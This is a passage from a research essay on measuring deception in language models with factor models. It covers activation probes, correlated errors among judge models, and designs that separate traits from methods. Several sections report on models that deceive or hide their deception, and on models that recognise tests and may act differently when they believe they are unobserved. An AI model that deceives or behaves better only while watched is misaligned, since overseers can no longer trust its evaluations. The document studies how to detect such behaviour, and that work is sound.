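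*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measured such angles in Llama 3.1 70B. The direction for each setting was the difference between the average activations of deceptive and honest responses. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. If the errors of the two activation probes in the running example correlated at 0.52, their error covariance would be 0.22, and the first loading would be estimated as 0.95 instead of 0.8. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the error correlation could be considerably higher or lower than the cosine.

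Early work on probes trained without labels gives a striking example of different algorithms making the same mistake. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, turns each question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer yes and x⁻ with the answer no. It looks for a probe p that minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rewards confident answers. The hope was that few features other than the model's knowledge would satisfy both.

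Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the questions can make both terms of the CCS loss zero. If the feature f is 0 or 1 for each question, setting p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f does this. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Two standard methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did CCS in many of its runs. All three identified the reviewers' opinions no better than chance. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the methods found her opinion. A researcher who took agreement between these methods as confirmation would have been wrong, because they all picked up the most prominent feature in the activations.

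Later methods have not removed the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its own method on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods on classifying political claims as factually correct or incorrect. All but one, an ensemble of probes based on principal components, produced labels that agreed more closely with the claims' political leaning than with their factual correctness.

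### One kind of deception or several

A probe that fails on a new dataset may have learned a confound, or the dataset may contain a different kind of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* argues that deception has several dimensions, partly because probes restricted to one direction lost much of the signal. Across models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, those probes had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, compared with 0.91 to 0.99 for probes that used five directions.

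But the single direction in this test was the first principal component, along which the activations vary most. An ordinary logistic regression also uses a single direction, w, and reached at least 0.998 on the same task. The result therefore shows that the direction of greatest variance is a weak probe, and is not evidence of several traits.

The study's transfer tests are more relevant. They used three datasets, containing instructed lies, deception in role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own estimated beliefs. These are the AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model:

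| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the new dataset did not help. Separate traits would explain scores near 0.5, but not scores of 0.15 or 0.22. Probes with scores that low rank responses in reverse, which suggests that some cue points to deception in one dataset and to honesty in another. The pattern also depends on the model, since the probe trained on role-play scored 0.85 on contradicted beliefs in a model with 4 billion parameters. The table probably reflects both distinct kinds of deception and errors that come from the datasets.

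In the same study, changes of style, such as asking the model to talk like a pirate, reduced the average score of the probe on the 27-billion-parameter model to 0.485, which made the probe weak rather than consistently wrong. Training on four of the styles gave an average of 0.983 on the other four. However, the researchers had also switched to a different layer, where a probe without the extra training already reached 0.921, so most of the recovery did not come from the added styles.

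Natarajan and colleagues argue for probes that each target one type of deception. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types, including white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the single probe that did best across all ten datasets had a mean of 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797.

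Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, but chance does not explain all of it. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets that each contained one known type of deception, the probe designed for that type was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases. These results support several partly separate traits, but not 16, and the researchers acknowledge that many probes may detect a common intention to deceive. Luikham also found considerable overlap. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, and the best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception.

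Even if deception takes several forms within one model's responses, one trait may be enough for a factor model across variants. Variants that lie often may also conceal often, just as the model averages for lies and omissions rose together in the first section's example. None of these studies tests whether lying and concealing rise together across variants, because each examines a few models in detail.

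### Scores that correlate and errors that correlate

There seem to be no published estimates of how strongly the errors of different activation probes correlate with each other or with the errors of behavioural tests. Natarajan and colleagues report the closest results, which are correlations between probes' scores. Six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.85. Two other clusters had averages of 0.53 and 0.59.

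Both the trait and shared errors contribute to these correlations, and a rough calculation suggests that the errors contribute a lot. Suppose every probe were as good as the ones chosen with hindsight, with an AUROC of 0.797. If scores are normally distributed and there are equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, each probe would correlate with the label at 0.51. Two such probes with independent errors would correlate at 0.51², or 0.26. To correlate at 0.85, their errors would have to correlate at (0.85 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or 0.80. To correlate at 0.53, their errors would have to correlate at 0.37.

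This estimate is crude because the published correlations pool ten datasets that differ in topic and style, and the labels don't record how deceptive each response is. Researchers with the original data could get a better estimate by subtracting each probe's average score for honest responses from its score for each honest response, doing the same for deceptive responses, and then correlating the remainders.

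*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes mixed results from comparing the accuracy of activation probes and text-based detectors. The probes matched or beat the detectors on many tasks but gave an automated auditor no advantage in another study. These comparisons don't show whether the two methods make the same mistakes, since two detectors with equal AUROCs can fail on entirely different responses. A three-family design therefore relies on an assumption that has not yet been tested directly, that activation probes and behavioural tests form separate families.

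### Nine judges and two votes

Researchers have directly measured how judge models' errors correlate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

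He recorded a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct answer, then correlated the judges' records. The 36 correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish converts this into a number of independent votes. If k scores have errors of variance σ² and every two errors correlate at φ, the error of their average has a variance of

σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

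The average of n independent scores would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges, n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

The panel of nine judges was correct in 72.0% of cases, and its best member in 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. The difficulty of the pairs explains little of these shared errors, because the mean correlation between judges' errors fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree.

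Judges from different developers were hardly more independent than judges from the same one. The mean correlation was 0.389 for pairs from different developers, and the two pairs from the same developer had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

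The result was stable. The number of votes stayed at about 2.2 when the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature changed, and fell to 1.94 when the judges were asked to reason step by step. Two other sets of language-inference questions gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a task of choosing the better of two responses gave 1.99. The Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed, was slightly less accurate than majority voting on the main task and differed from it by less than one percentage point on the others.

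None of these tasks involves rating deception, and the correlations are across items, not across the models a judge rates. So 0.391 isn't an estimate of the error covariance in the running example, but it does show how little a larger panel might help.

Suppose nine judges rate the scenario test, each with a loading of 0.6 on the trait, and all their error comes from judging and correlates at 0.391 between judges. Averaging the ratings raises the loading to 0.74, but it would raise it to 0.91 if their errors were independent. If the team instead entered the ratings as nine probes, every pair would correlate at 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.391 = 0.61. One factor with loadings of 0.78 would fit those correlations perfectly and satisfy every tetrad, but it would correlate only 0.77 with the trait because it would also include the judges' shared error.

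### How widely models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

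This measures which wrong answer two models choose when both fail, while Kohli's correlation measures whether they fail on the same items. Both are relevant to judges, because a judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the model's wrong answer as right.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

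Choosing judges from different developers is therefore not enough to make their errors independent, and using better models may make the problem worse. The more recent results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) fit this pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

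Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, often most for those from its own company, and underestimated the accuracy of more accurate models. This kind of error is especially harmful to a factor analysis because it depends on which model is being judged, so averaging over questions does not remove it.

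A shared judge can also introduce the same error into seemingly unrelated probes. Luikham used GPT-4.1 Mini to label spontaneous responses as honest or deceptive, trained activation probes on those labels, and used the same judge to rate the model's behaviour in his other experiments. The judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of responses for fabrication and 82% for omission, but it sometimes counted answers as omissions just for leaving out irrelevant details. An activation probe trained on such labels could learn to treat short answers as deceptive, and a behavioural test scored by the same judge would make the same mistake. In the running example, an activation probe and the scenario test would then have correlated errors, even though they belong to different families.

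Another model, GPT-5 mini, wrote all of Luikham's scenarios. If a generator tends to use the same cues to signal an opportunity to deceive, every test built from its scenarios may depend partly on how a variant responds to those cues. Nobody seems to have measured how much correlation, if any, this adds. A questionnaire doesn't need the judge and may not need the generator, but it has its own response biases.

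### When the model recognises the test

According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognises a test may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no real consequences. The resulting error can go in either direction.

A factor analysis depends on how the variants differ. If every variant recognised the tests and became less deceptive by the same amount, the average scores would fall but the covariances would not change. If only some variants do this, their scores fall together on every affected probe, and the tetrads may not reveal it, as in the previous section's example.

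Better scenarios may reduce the problem but probably cannot remove it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models are currently unlikely to perform in ordinary use. A well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

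*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's recognition of a test as an additional variable that affects its behaviour. A model may respond to this recognition by accident, because test prompts resemble one another, or strategically, because it pursues different goals when it thinks it is unobserved. The paper argues that behaviour within the test cannot distinguish accidental from strategic responses. A strategic response is worse for the factor model because it probably depends on the trait, with the most deceptive variants hiding the most.

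One remedy is to measure recognition, for example by counting how often each variant mentions a test, and include it in the statistical model as a separate variable. Such a count misses recognition that a variant does not express. Activation probes might find it, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* relays a warning that the format of the prompts can confound them. A single measure may also not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models from seven families, argues that different benchmarks capture different aspects of recognition. If so, a single method factor for "knows it is a test" would still attribute part of the shared error to the trait.

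## Designs that separate the trait from the method

When probes share an error, a researcher can sometimes separate it from the trait by choosing probes that the error and the trait affect differently. For example, a questionnaire about honesty can mix statements that a deceptive model should accept with statements that it should reject. A habit of agreeing makes a model more likely to accept both kinds of statement, while deception makes it more likely to accept the first kind and reject the second.

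Each design in the table identifies something that an ordinary set of probes does not, but it needs assumptions that the scores can test only in part.

| Design | What the researcher varies | What this separates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed items | The direction of the statement | The trait from a preference for one end of the scale | Both kinds of item respond equally strongly to the trait and to the preference |
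| Crossed ratings | Models, items and repetitions | A model's reactions to particular items from its general offset and from noise | The parts add up and are unrelated |
| Several traits by several methods | Traits and methods together | Trait variance from method variance | Method effects are unrelated to the traits, and usually to one another |
| Judges with outside references | Who rates the response | The quality of the response from the judges' shared error | All raters respond equally to quality, and all judges equally to the shared error |

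### Reversed items

An item is forward-keyed if a high answer indicates a high level of the trait, and reverse-keyed if a high answer indicates a low level. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff) uses this contrast to measure response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item is about.

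Let m be the midpoint of the scale, T a model's trait level relative to that midpoint, and b its response bias. With enough items for random noise to average out, the model's mean answers to forward and reversed items are

F = m + T + b and R = m − T + b.

Across models, the covariance of the two means is

cov(F, R) = cov(T + b, −T + b) = var(b) − var(T),

because the two terms containing cov(T, b) cancel. A positive covariance therefore means that the models differ more in bias than in the trait. The two means also give estimates for each model, since (F − R)/2 equals T and (F + R)/2 − m equals b.

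The two halves of this questionnaire can separate the trait from the bias, which two ordinary probes cannot do, only because the researcher assumes the loadings in advance (1 and −1 on the trait, 1 and 1 on the bias). If trait and bias are also uncorrelated, F and R each have a variance of var(T) + var(b). The bias's share of that variance is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R.

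Meyer and colleagues gave 56 language models a 300-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits and compared them with 20,993 people who had answered the same items. For neuroticism, the correlation between raw scores on forward-keyed items (F) and reverse-keyed items (R) was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, the shares were 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations remained positive without them, at 0.55 to 0.74. Among open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

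The same equations explain why a questionnaire can look consistent without measuring a trait. Before scoring, researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items so that a high score always indicates more of the trait. This also flips the sign of the bias in those items. Two items with the same keying then have a covariance of var(T) + var(b), and two with opposite keying have var(T) − var(b). If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance in a long questionnaire is close to

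var(T) + (1 − 2p)² var(b).

With no reversed items, bias adds to consistency as much as a trait would. With half of them reversed, it adds almost nothing.

Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 instruments, including risk questionnaires and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In a lottery task, always picking option B is the equivalent of always agreeing. Instruments with a larger share of reversed items tended to have a lower average correlation between items, and this relationship was stronger in language models (a correlation of −0.95) than in people (−0.41). Instruments with almost no reversed items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 in models, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. For balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. The pattern held in all ten prompting conditions.

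Suppose the honesty questionnaire in the running example has only forward-keyed items, and response bias makes up 0.25 of its 0.75 error variance. Rewriting half the items in the opposite direction would remove that 0.25, reducing the total variance from 1 to 0.75. The loading would rise from 0.50 to 0.5/√0.75, or 0.58, and the questionnaire would no longer share this bias with other rating scales.

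Rewording the items would not correct for deliberate concealment. A deceptive variant that is concealing its deception will reject "I mislead users" and accept "I tell users the truth". These answers are consistent with each other, so the equations give a low estimate of the trait. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about socially desirable answers in general.

### Testing the assumptions about reversed items

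A correlation between trait and bias distorts the estimate of bias's share of the variance only slightly, because it changes the variances of F and R but not their covariance. If bias accounts for 84% of the variance and correlates at 0.5 with the trait, the formula (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R, gives 87%.

Unequal weights matter far more. Suppose trait and bias vary equally, but the models' answers to reversed items don't depend on the trait at all. F then has a variance of 2, R has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. The formula attributes 85% of the variance to bias, but the correct figure for the forward items is 50%. This is close to the published result.

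Weights could be unequal because models misread negations, which are common in reversed items. Meyer and colleagues repeated the personality analysis without negated reversed items, and the correlations changed by only −0.03 to +0.08. This makes misreading an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. A researcher can check for unequal weights by comparing the variances of F and R, which should be equal, but a difference could also come from a relation between trait and bias.

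Like a loading, the bias share depends on which models are measured. If the variances across released models were 0.84 for bias and 0.16 for the trait, and a team then fine-tuned variants until the trait variance reached 1.6 with the bias variance unchanged, the bias share would fall from 84% to 34% (0.84/2.44). The result for 56 released models is therefore a reason for caution about inventories, but it doesn't estimate the bias share for the 200 variants.

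Meyer and colleagues list further limits. They tested only models with post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), each in its default state and at temperature zero, which removes random sampling. Their equation has no term for other response habits, such as avoiding the extremes of the scale. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", may make little sense for a language model, so the study can't show whether models lack stable traits or whether these instruments fail to measure them.

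### An earlier claim that inventories are reliable

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) were more favourable in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models and found that some gave reliable and valid personality scores under specific prompts, especially larger models and those tuned to follow instructions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, repeats this finding but adds that, unlike a stable human disposition, a model's personality can easily be steered by prompts.

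The two studies differ mainly in what varied. While Meyer and colleagues compared whole models, Serapio-García and colleagues compared profiles within one model. They gave each model the questionnaires 1,250 times, combining 50 short biographies with different wordings of the instructions and the rating scale, and told it to match its answers to the biography. They then checked whether the items of a scale agreed with one another across these 1,250 profiles, and whether two personality inventories gave similar results.

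Response bias probably doesn't explain the consistency that Serapio-García and colleagues found on their main inventory, because its forward and reversed items are nearly balanced. The consistency may well be real, but it shows that a model can play a given character coherently over hundreds of items, not that two models with different default scores differ in personality. The agreement between the two inventories is weaker evidence, since both are rating scales and each profile used the same biography and wording for both. Any effect of the wording on the ratings could raise the correlation between the inventories.

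### Crossed ratings

A researcher can also separate sources of variation by having every model rate every item several times. Kriegmair and Wulff did this with words, as described in the first section. Three covariances separate the parts of each rating:

- Two models' ratings of the same word share only the effect of the word.
- One model's ratings of two different words share only the model's offset.
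- One model's repeated ratings of the same word share the word effect, the offset and the model's particular reaction to that word.

Subtracting the other two covariances from the last one leaves the variance of the particular reactions. Without repeated ratings, the researcher couldn't separate these reactions from noise.

Agreement about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average. Kriegmair and Wulff label this part "trait", but it describes the words, not a disposition of any model. The share due to the particular reactions ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. The same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to such reactions in simulated data that had none.

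The reactions were also consistent across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's reactions on each scale from reactions on the other 13. A model's own reactions explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as other models' reactions did. This is good evidence that models differ in lasting ways that a preference for high numbers can't explain.

Readiness to deceive would instead appear mostly in the offset, together with response bias. Adding reversed items to the crossed design would separate the two. The number of models still limits precision. With ten normally distributed offsets, the estimate of their variance has a standard error of about 47% of its value (√(2/9)), no matter how many words the models rate.

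### Several traits by several methods

Reversed items deal with one kind of error, but activation probes and scenario tests have errors that rewording would not reverse. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose the team measures deception and sycophancy in its variants, each with an activation probe and a scenario test. Every score has a loading of 0.6 on its trait and 0.5 on its method. The traits correlate at 0.5, and the two method effects are unrelated to each other and to the traits. The correlations are then:

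| | Deception, activation | Sycophancy, activation | Deception, scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, activation | 0.43 | | |
| Deception, scenario | 0.36 | 0.18 | |
| Sycophancy, scenario | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Two probes of the same trait with different methods correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Probes that differ in both trait and method correlate at 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, because the traits correlate at 0.5. If the traits differ but the method is the same, the shared method adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probes correlate at 0.18 + 0.25 = 0.43.

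Campbell and Fiske wanted the same-trait correlations to be higher than all the others. Here they fall between 0.18 and 0.43, so the activation probe for deception correlates more strongly with the activation probe for sycophancy than with the scenario test for deception. A team that measured only deception would have seen a single correlation of 0.36 and could not have detected the method effect.

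Researchers later turned the matrix into a factor model in which each score depends on one trait factor, one method factor and an error:

score = λ × trait + μ × method + error.

The usual version allows traits to correlate with each other and methods to correlate with each other, but assumes that traits and methods are uncorrelated. Three traits and three methods give nine probes, which have 45 variances and covariances. The model has 33 unknowns: 18 loadings, 9 error variances, 3 correlations between traits and 3 between methods. With 12 more moments than unknowns, the data appear sufficient to identify the model and test it.

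### Why the trait-method model often fails

The model is not identified if the trait loadings are all equal and the method loadings are all equal. The covariance of any two probes is then a trait part plus a method part, so adding a constant to every trait part, including the trait variances, and subtracting it from every method part leaves every covariance unchanged.

The next table does this with the numbers from the example.

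| | True values | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from each trait | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Covariance between traits | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Variance from each method | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Covariance between methods | 0 | 0.10 |
| Same trait, different methods | 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 | 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.18 + 0.25 = 0.43 | 0.08 + 0.35 = 0.43 |
| Different traits and methods | 0.18 + 0 = 0.18 | 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 |

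In the alternative, the trait loading is 0.51 instead of 0.6 and the correlation between deception and sycophancy is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Even if the team rules out negative covariances between traits and between methods, each trait could explain anything from 18% to 36% of a score's variance. In practice, if all the scores tend to rise together, the variants may differ in a general tendency to misbehave, or all the methods may share an error.

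Grayson and Marsh proved a general version of this result in 1994, and Bee, Koch and Eid (2023) restate it in *A General Theorem and Proof for the Identification of Composed CFA Models*. The loadings form a table with one row per probe and one column per factor. The trait-method model is not identified if the columns are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero. This happens when the loadings are equal, because the trait columns then add up to a multiple of the sum of the method columns.

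Real loadings are rarely exactly equal, but nearly equal loadings also make the estimates unstable. Bee and colleagues cite Kenny and Kashy (1992), who found that underidentified models give misleading estimates that other samples don't reproduce. More units help if the loadings differ clearly, but not if the probes are so similar that their loadings are equal.

Fixing the correlations between methods at zero removes the ambiguity in the example, because only the true values then fit. Doing so assumes that probe families have unrelated errors, which the odd-cycle rule also requires. A team that crosses several traits with several methods therefore still has to defend that assumption.

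### Using one method factor fewer

Michael Eid proposed a different solution in 2000. The researcher chooses one method as a reference and includes method factors only for the others. The probes that use the reference method then depend only on their trait factors, which makes the columns of loadings linearly independent. Bee and colleagues report that such models usually converge and rarely produce impossible estimates.

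However, the trait factor now represents the trait as the reference method measures it, including that method's shared error. Suppose the team takes several scenario tests for each trait as the reference. With the loadings above, deception contributes 0.36 and the method 0.25 to the variance that the deception tests share. The trait factor for deception therefore correlates with deception itself at 0.6/√0.61, or 0.77. The trait factors for deception and sycophancy correlate at 0.43/0.61, or 0.70, although the traits themselves correlate at 0.5.

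Any method can serve as the reference, and the choice changes what the factors mean. The model makes sense if the team trusts one method more than the rest and wants to know how the others deviate from it. If nobody has a reason to trust the scenario tests, leaving out their method factor only hides their error.

### One method factor per family

A team that cares only about deception can use a bifactor model, in which all the probes share one general factor, the trait, and each probe family also has its own method factor. All the factors are uncorrelated. With three or more families, the trait loadings are identified without this structure. With only two, the method factors can supply the information needed to identify them, but only if one family is large enough.

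Three probes in each of two families are not enough to separate the trait from the method, even though they give 21 moments for 18 unknowns. Multiplying one family's trait loadings by a constant and dividing the other's by it leaves the covariances between the families unchanged, as shown in the earlier section on correlated errors. For a range of such constants, one method factor per family can account for the rest of the three covariances within that family.

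A fourth probe in one family changes this. Suppose the team has four activation probes and one scenario test with a trait loading of 0.6.

| Activation probe | Trait loading | Method loading | Correlation with scenario test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

The team observes the last column and the correlations among the activation probes, including σ₁₂ = 0.62, σ₃₄ = 0.44, σ₁₃ = 0.50 and σ₂₄ = 0.77. Call the squared loading of the scenario test s. The trait's contribution to σ₁₂ must then be 0.48 × 0.42/s, or 0.2016/s. The rest comes from the method factor, and the same holds for the other pairs. If there is only one method factor, the remainders must satisfy a tetrad:

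(0.62 − 0.2016/s)(0.44 − 0.108/s) = (0.50 − 0.1728/s)(0.77 − 0.126/s).

When both sides are multiplied out, they contain the same term in 1/s², which cancels. The remaining equation is linear, and its solution is s = 0.36, so the scenario test has a loading of 0.6. Dividing its correlations by 0.6 gives the four loadings of the activation probes.

The calculation fails if three of the four activation probes have the same ratio of method loading to trait loading, because both sides are then equal for every s. If the ratios are similar but not equal, sampling error will dominate the result. The team should therefore include activation probes that it expects a flaw to affect very differently, for example some that separate truth from obedience in their training data and some that do not. The design also assumes a single method factor, so the value of s will be wrong if two of the activation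 probes share another source of error, such as the same training examples.

A bifactor model that is identified by itself may no longer be identified when the team relates it to another variable. Suppose there are three families, the loadings are equal within each family, and the team wants to know whether the trait or the method factors predict deception in ordinary use. All the probes in a family have the same covariance with this outcome, so the team has only three different covariances from which to estimate four relations, one for the trait and one for each method factor. Bee and colleagues prove that if a researcher leaves all the covariances between two identified models free, the combined model is identified only if the columns of loadings are linearly independent in both. Dropping one method factor meets this condition, with the change of meaning described above.

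### Trait-method comparisons of language models

Most published studies of language models compare two methods without fitting such a model. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires about the Big Five and self-regulation, then tested them on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Research has linked these behaviours to particular traits in people. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, which is close to chance.

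The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 68% and 64%, but neither was clearly above chance. Each model's results come from different prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. A stable trait does not vary across these, so weak associations within a single model are compatible with stable differences between models.

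Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt an agreeable persona. This strongly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness but had little or inconsistent effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion. A persona of high self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking. The gap between questionnaires and tasks may be a method effect, or agreeableness and sycophancy may be separate traits in a language model, even if they are related in people. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need a questionnaire and a task for each trait, so that they could compare correlations between measures of the same trait with correlations between measures of different traits.

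*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trait-method framework for evaluating language models more generally. It represents a model's outputs as points in a space and describes nine existing measures as distances or widths in that space. The framework treats an observed shift in the outputs as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error. The methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing, translation or a longer conversation. If a model's answers change after translation but not after paraphrasing, the framework attributes the change to the method rather than to general instability. It excludes arithmetic, formal logic and code, where one changed character can reverse the meaning.

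The idea is sound, but the proposed matrix does not cross its traits with its methods. It uses paraphrasing, translation and longer conversations only to measure instability, and other methods to measure a model's position and range of views. No two traits share a method, so the matrix lacks the pairs that revealed the method effect in the example above. To separate trait variance from method variance, the framework would need to apply each change of prompt to all three traits.

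### Judges with outside references

Judge models share errors, as Kohli found with a panel of nine, so researchers often compare the judges' ratings with an outside reference such as human scores. Researchers usually assume that the reference's errors are unrelated to the judges' errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, shows how to estimate the correlation between these errors, given at least two judges and two references. The units in this design are responses, and the quantity of interest is their quality.

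Let t be the quality of a response and c the error that the judges share. Each judge's rating J and each reference score A is

J = t + c + own error and A = t + hc + own error,

where h measures how far the reference has the judges' shared error. It is 0 for a clean reference and differs between references. The quality, the shared error and the individual errors are all unrelated. With V for variance, the observable covariances are

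- between two judges: K = V(t) + V(c)
- between a judge and reference 1 or 2: M₁ = V(t) + h₁V(c) and M₂ = V(t) + h₂V(c)
- between the two references: P = V(t) + h₁h₂V(c)

Subtracting V(t) from each and multiplying gives (K − V(t))(P − V(t)) = (M₁ − V(t))(M₂ − V(t)), because both sides equal h₁h₂V(c)². The squares of V(t) cancel, as in the calculation with four activation probes, which leaves

V(t) = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

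For example, suppose the quality has a variance of 0.5, the shared error has a variance of 0.4, and h is 0.25 for one reference and 0.5 for the other. The covariances are then K = 0.90, M₁ = 0.60, M₂ = 0.70 and P = 0.55, and the formula gives 0.075/0.15 = 0.5. A researcher who trusted the first reference completely would take M₁ as the variance of the quality and get 0.6.

The denominator equals V(c)(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), so the formula fails when either h is 1. A reference with an h of 1 has the shared error to the same degree as the judges and is in effect another judge. The estimates become very imprecise when either h is close to 1. When Sunkavalli simulated 40,000 responses, raising the correlation between one reference's error and the shared error from 0.98 to 0.99 made the standard deviation of the estimate fifteen times as large.

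He also simulated the usual practice of trusting one reference, which resembles Eid's choice of a reference method. The second reference's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the shared error. As the trusted reference's correlation with the shared error rose from 0 to 0.6, the estimate for the second reference fell from 0.502 to −0.002, so the second reference wrongly appeared free of the shared error. The new formula still gave 0.501.

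Judges from the same model family may share an additional error, which raises the covariance between them but not between judges from different families. Sunkavalli therefore calculates K only from pairs of judges from different families, which removes the additional error exactly. The difference between same-family and different-family covariances gives the variance of that error. In a simulation with six judges from three families and a true correlation of 0.7, the ordinary estimate fell to 0.650 as the family error grew, while the estimate from different-family pairs stayed at 0.696 or 0.697.

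This correction may remove little in practice, since Kohli found that judges from different developers shared nearly as much error as judges from the same one. It also doesn't help if all the judges use the same prompt template and the template adds an error that the references don't share, because no comparison within the panel can separate that error from c. An error that affects judges and references equally is also undetectable, and the formula counts it as quality.

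If judges and references all give ratings in a few ordered categories, such as 1 to 5, their contamination cannot be identified, however many references there are. With such judges, the method needs at least three references with continuous scores.

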